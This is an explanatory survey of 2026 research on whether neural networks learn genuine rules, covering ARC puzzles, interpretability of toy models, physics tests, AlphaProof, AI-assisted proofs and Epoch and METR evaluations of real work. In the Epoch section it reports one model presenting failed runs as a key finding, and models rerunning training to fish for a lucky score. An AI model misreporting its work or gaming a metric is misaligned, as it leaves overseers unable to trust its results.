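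When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but solved only 29 percent, and Gemini stated it for 24 percent but solved only 6 percent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

Beger and colleagues found that answers, right or wrong, matched the stated rule in more than 90 percent of cases. The stated rules are therefore a reasonable guide to the rules the model used, though the two may differ. When the researchers replaced the code numbers with symbols such as & and @, the score of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from about 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. They think training on ARC puzzles had made the model depend too much on the numbers. This is plausible because there is other evidence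 of ARC data in training sets. The symbols may also be harder for a language model to read.

### Putting one rule to several uses

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than answer one question. *PotARCin*, a test from three of the same researchers, gives a model the examples from an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and sets it five tasks:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow it
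- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The three best-known models tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right grid for 84 to 89 percent of the public training puzzles. Gemini passed all five tasks on 58 percent of the puzzles and Claude on only 38 percent, although their scores on the ordinary test were similar. On 50 newly made puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8 percent of the time.

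Part of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 percent when given a single task five times. The difference is small, so much of the failure looks like ordinary unreliability rather than an inability to use the rule in a new way.

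The models also gave answers that contradicted programs they had written correctly. But each task began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without its program. A person would normally remember the rule. The researchers did not test people on the five tasks, and they mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort. The models predate the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, so these results may already be out of date for the best models.

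*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models with public weights can apply the same rule repeatedly, using 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It solved 63 percent of the grids overall. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1 percent of the puzzles, so it probably had a reliable rule for some of them. For the rest, it may have had a partial rule, or it may have had the right rule but made slips, since one wrong cell makes a grid incorrect.

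A network with 18 million parameters, trained from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, solved all ten grids in 2 percent of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it solved all ten in 58 percent, more than any of the language models did with three examples. This supports the critics' complaint that networks use experience poorly, but it also shows that a small network can find many of these rules given enough examples.

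Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal representations of Qwen3.5-27B. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations, even when their grids looked different. This is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

### Addition on a circle

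Researchers have worked out the complete calculation in only a few very simple networks. The best-known example does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that had learned to add this way. The numbers wrapped around at 113 (*A Toy Model of Universality*, 2023).

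The method is easier to follow with numbers that wrap around at 5. To add 3 and 4:

1. Place the numbers 0 to 4 evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Then 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288.
2. Add the angles to get 504 degrees, and take away a full turn of 360. This leaves 144.
3. The number at 144 degrees is 2, which is the answer.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as:

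```
cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y
```

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the total. The score is 1 when there is no gap and lower otherwise. The network does this on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. For 3 + 4, two circles give these scores:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
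| Numbers 72 degrees apart | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Numbers 144 degrees apart | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single circle would be enough here, but with 113 numbers, neighbours on it are only about 3 degrees apart and their scores are almost equal. The same neighbours may be far apart on another circle. The networks used between three and eight circles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

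Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the weights and by removing parts of the calculation to see the effect. They also found that, during training, the network first memorised the sums in its training data, then gradually built the circles, and finally removed what it had memorised. Its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly, but the mechanism behind this had been developing for some time.

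This is clear evidence that ordinary training can produce an exact rule that nobody wrote into the network. It counts against Chollet's doubt that gradient descent would find the exact program for a task like addition, but only partly, because this task has just 12,769 possible sums of two numbers and the network has no input for a number above 112, whereas long addition works for numbers of any length. Networks trained with other settings learned different mechanisms for the same task, so researchers cannot assume that every network with perfect answers uses the same one.

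### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

Language models do ordinary arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models they studied used a "bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each support some answers over others. One unit in a network, for example, favours the answers 5, 05 and 005, and the researchers link it to results between 4 and 6.

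The following invented example shows how such rules could add 47 and 38:

- One number is in the 40s and the other in the 30s, so favour answers from 70 to 89.
- The last digits are 7 and 8, so favour answers that end in 5.
- The first number is above 45 and the second above 35, so favour answers above 80.

Only 85 fits all three rules, while 75 and 95 each fit two. This process gets the right answer without carrying a one. With enough overlapping rules, a model could be right nearly all the time, and a test of ordinary sums would not reveal how it worked. It would be more likely to fail on unusually long numbers, where the rules have gaps.

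The networks' very different training may explain the contrast. The small network practised only one closed task, whereas arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model learns from text, and rough methods may be good enough to predict most of it. Neither study tested this explanation.

The finding is mostly out of date as a description of what language models can do with numbers, because it concerns answers that a model gives immediately, and models in 2026 can write out the steps of long addition or run a program. But a reasoning model still produces each small step with a network, so we can still ask whether the right steps rest on the right rule.

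### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on an 8 by 8 board. A new piece flips any of the opponent's pieces that lie in a line between it and another piece of the player's colour. A list of moves gives the square of each new piece but leaves out the flips, so a reader has to work out the board from the whole list to know which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It almost always predicted legal moves. Simple probes like those used on AlphaZero did badly at finding the state of each square in the network's activity, but more complex probes recovered the board accurately. A complex probe might work out part of the board itself rather than read it from the network, so the researchers' stronger evidence came from editing the network's representation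 of the board. Its predicted moves then changed to suit the edited board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the simple probes had failed. They had tested for black and white pieces, but the network represents each piece as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Simple probes for these categories worked well, and editing the representations changed the predicted moves, as it had before. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven families of language model and also found evidence for an internal board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

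Others doubt that this amounts to a coherent model of the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT that found a bag of heuristics there too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained networks on Othello moves and then trained them to output the full board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have recovered just enough of the board to do the task they were first trained on.

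Their own results also contain evidence on the other side. After some further training, a transformer that had learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without that earlier training. So in learning to predict moves, the network learned something about the board that it could reuse. The two sides are partly measuring different things, and they could both be right if the network uses many local rules that track the board well enough to find legal moves but leave errors elsewhere.

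### Planets without gravity

Vafa's group designed its main test to find out which assumptions shape how a network learns a new task. If the network has learned a model of its subject, its answers on that task should also be based on the model.

The researchers chose planets because their history contains a similar step. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits accurately as ellipses, but this did not explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. The experiment went as follows:

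1. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun.
2. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect.
3. They trained it further on a new task, which was to give the strength of the force on a planet, with examples from about 9,000 simulated systems.
4. They used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers.

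The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's law. Three are shown below, with m1 and m2 for the two masses and r for the distance:

```
Newton's law:   force is proportional to  m1 × m2 / r²
Sample 2:       force is proportional to  cos(cos(2.19 × m1))
Sample 4:       force is proportional to  sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)
Sample 5:       force is proportional to  cos(cos(e^m2))
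```

Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance cuts the force on it to a quarter. The formulas for samples 2 and 5 don't depend on distance. A simple program given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network might have been unable to learn that mass from orbits alone. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the further training. In another test, on our own solar system, they gave the network only 1 percent of the true forces, scaled so that mass did not matter, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a formula that was not Newton's.

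### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Its internal map of space was still badly distorted after training, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

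Liu's group gave its networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise in training so that small errors would not build up. The result depended on how much of the orbit the network could use. With 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two the reverse was true.

Two positions are enough because they show how fast the planet is moving. If the planet moves along a line from 10 to 12, it would reach 14 next without any force. If it reaches 13.5 instead, the force must have pulled it back by 0.5. A network given only two positions must therefore calculate the pull, whereas one given a long record can continue the curve instead.

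This is good evidence that a transformer can represent forces. It answers Vafa's test less well, because Liu and colleagues only used probes and did not check whether the network would apply the force to a new task. They also used a sun of the same strength in every system and knew which law they were looking for when they limited the network to two positions. The network with the longer record made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured the ellipse.

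*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that the test can damage the physics a network has already learned, because it trains the network further, and that simple probes are a safer way to look for that physics. Vafa's group chose further training because people use such models by adapting them to new tasks. A network might therefore contain the right information and still fail to use it, which would matter to anyone relying on the network.

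Another objection is that the network is far smaller than today's leading models. Liu's group found that giving each position a longer list of numbers helped very little, while more data and fewer intervals helped more. But those networks were also small, so this does not show what a very large one would learn.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten of the 450 forces, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models could have stated Newton's law if asked. Gick and Holyoak's readers similarly failed to connect the general's story with the tumour.

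That trial covered only five solar systems, and its models are now more than a year old, so it no longer shows what the best models can do. The result for the small network is less dated because it concerns what a network learns from predicting positions alone. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about a model that was also trained on physics textbooks and can test a formula by writing a program.

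## Mathematics and paid work: evidence outside puzzles and games

People chose the rules of the puzzles, games and simulated planets beforehand. In mathematical research nobody knows the answer in advance, and in most jobs nobody has written down the rules either. Mathematics is still like games in one useful way, because a computer can check a finished proof.

### Turning proof into a game

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to prove theorems by a method modelled on AlphaZero's. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It treats proving a theorem as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and a move is a short instruction called a tactic. Lean either rejects the tactic or shows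 what is left to prove, and AlphaProof wins when nothing is left.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

| Move | What is left to prove |
|---|---|
| (start) | If a and b are even, a + b is even |
| Write a as 2m and b as 2n | 2m + 2n is twice some whole number |
| Propose m + n as that number | 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) |
| Simplify by algebra | Nothing |

The program could have proposed m instead of m + n. Lean would accept this as a legal move, but the program would then have to prove 2m + 2n = 2m, which is false unless n is zero. It would have to go back and try another move. As in chess, a neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search explores where the moves lead.

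Proof differs from chess in having no limit on the number of possible moves, because a tactic can contain any expression. It also has no opponent, so AlphaProof could not create its own practice by playing against itself. It needed a large supply of problems:

1. The network first learned from code, mathematical text and proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. A system based on Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, as Hubert and colleagues report.
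3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because it was still a definite statement to settle.
4. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on those before trying again, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*. This resembles the test-time training that won the 2024 ARC competition.

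According to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. People had translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in all.

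AlphaProof is the best example of a game-playing method succeeding outside games. The method still needed a million problems written by people, a language model to translate them and an exact checker. The result was another narrow system, which could only prove statements. Its developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

### The unit distance conjecture

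The most famous results of 2026 came from language models instead. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points form four such pairs at the corners of a unit square, and five at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

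People posed the problem, the model found the proof, and people checked it. The conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so a search through any finite number of arrangements could not refute it. The model had to find a general construction and prove that it keeps producing more pairs than the conjecture allows.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. It implies the best possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value.

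Anthropic's Claude first attempted the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. It failed, but proved a new result about the share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line. The result came largely from extended search. All 650 ideas in Claude's first session failed. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 subagents, ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of small programs. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, and two of the company's mathematicians did so. Scientific American reported that mathematicians were impressed, but that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

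About three months later, Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how they found it. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions.

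Mathematicians normally find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to 1 million would need 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and described dozens of comparable moments.

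Alpöge chose the direction by combining two very different ideas from a simplified setting and finding where to apply them in the full problem. After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." This account suggests that new ideas were decisive, and that some of the most important were Claude's. These ideas built on existing mathematics, as nearly all new mathematics does. Alpöge works for Anthropic and is the only source for how credit is divided, though the proof's correctness doesn't depend on this account.

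Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The Lean community certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) describes a 76,000-line version that existed five days after the release, and says that computer checks confirmed both versions. Claude had evidently found a correct proof before anybody had a tidy one. Mathematicians also want to understand *why* a theorem is true, which a computer check does not explain.

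Before the Riemann proof, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued in an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Companies also announce successes more often than failures, so it was reasonable to suspect models were solving only the famous problems that happened to suit them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that this suspicion is much harder to maintain now. For decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem whose solution would show that AI had become dangerously capable. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a solution around 2035.

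### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

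*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well AI models did tasks from Epoch's own work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, where they made mistakes that a competent employee would probably notice. When Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

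*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

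They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be their most serious weakness, because a model that cannot recognise better work has little to learn from when it practises alone. AlphaProof did not have this problem because Lean checked whether its proofs were correct.

The study covers only a few tasks at one organisation, and a model may fail a single attempt through bad luck. The finding that no model passed any task also understates what the models can do, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably. Epoch now partly automates that step, so the test tends to lose tasks as models master them.

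GPT-6 Astra's scores show how uneven one model can be. The mathematics score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, hidden games, with the Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics problems | 98% |
| Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, at base difficulty | 98% of runs won |
| The same game at its hardest difficulty | 17% of runs won |
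| Epoch's work tasks | 65% of requirements met |

These percentages measure different things, so the differences between them are not meaningful. But near-perfect play in unfamiliar games did not bring the ability to do an Epoch researcher's job. Astra also has gaps within games. It trails the best human players at Slay the Spire, who win an estimated 85 percent of runs at the hardest difficulty.

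### Inventing a training method, and moving a body

Epoch also tested whether models could make an original discovery in machine learning, the kind of invention that ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to develop a new way to train language models. The target was the improvement that researchers had achieved with SDPO, a recent method that neither model had encountered.

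Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data still failed to match SDPO's improvement, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

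This result complicates the common explanation that models do well wherever a computer can score the answer. A computer could score the work here, but each score took hours and depended partly on luck, whereas checking a proof gives the same pass or fail every time. Machine-learning research is closer to medicine or business in this respect, because the researcher has to decide whether an apparent improvement is real.

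Results from other kinds of work are uneven too. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of 12 percent on tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. They designed the test to be hard for the strongest models, so the score is weak evidence about ordinary jobs.

Language models can also do some simulated physical work, which might seem the furthest from their training. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This is surprisingly good for a general-purpose language model, and is evidence that such models can handle more than words. But it is far from reliable, and a simulator leaves out much of what goes wrong with a real robot.

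### How long a task a model can finish

The evaluation group METR measures progress by task length. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve of roughly this form:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 75 percent of 9-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks. An employer who wants 80 percent success can only give it tasks that take a person up to about 7 hours.

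In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold a year.

Two reanalyses suggest treating time horizons in hours with caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rapid growth is much better established than the current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling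 time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

METR also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. But the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task in a year. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

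### Why the results are so uneven

One possible explanation is that today's methods still depend on plentiful data and quick, exact checks, which mathematics and coding provide but most jobs do not. This fits the failures at Epoch and on METR's judgement tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the parts of a job that are hard to specify, even if AI takes over every task that somebody can define. His group found that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, though he accepts that they may overcome this soon.

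The other explanation is that these gaps are temporary, as the one on ARC-AGI-3 was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". On this view, the weak areas will improve as the strong ones did. The improvement in evaluation design supports this view, because that work has no automatic checker. Epoch's top score also rose from 65 to 82 percent between October and November, although OpenAI's best model stayed at 65 percent.

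The two explanations predict different rates of improvement. If the gaps are closing, AI should improve at ordinary work at least as fast as at checkable tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At 80 percent success, benchmark trends implied task lengths 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, which is worse for the scaling view than a constant 18-month lag would be.

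Naam's comparison is rough because it sets an extrapolation from benchmarks against a different collection of tasks, and four months is a short period. Still, together with METR's results, it suggests that AI systems are improving at both kinds of work, and faster at checkable work. This supports the first explanation as an account of the present, but it doesn't show that the slower progress will stop.

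### What this means for claim (c)

The 2026 models are a better test than AlphaZero of claim (c), that scaling alone will not reach human level, because they are very large and can work in many subjects. One family of models can prove theorems, write software and attempt graphic design without being retrained for each.

The mathematical results seriously weaken the critics' second premise, that trained networks fail on cases unlike their training data, because no training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The results are nearly irrelevant to the third premise, about learning from little experience, since Claude had trained on far more mathematics than any person could read.

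They cannot refute (c) itself, partly because many factors besides size were involved. Alpöge chose the approach, and Lean could check the argument. The timeline in Alpöge's letter also begins with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 about a "Stepanov determinant", so the successful attempt could build on mathematics that the summer attempt did not have. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these contributions from the effect of a larger or better-trained model.

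The best current evidence for (c) is that models are bad at tasks such as choosing a useful experiment or noticing that a striking result comes from a mistake in the set-up. This evidence would be much stronger if larger models of the same design stayed equally bad at these tasks. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks without a clear way to check the results, according to Newsroom America.
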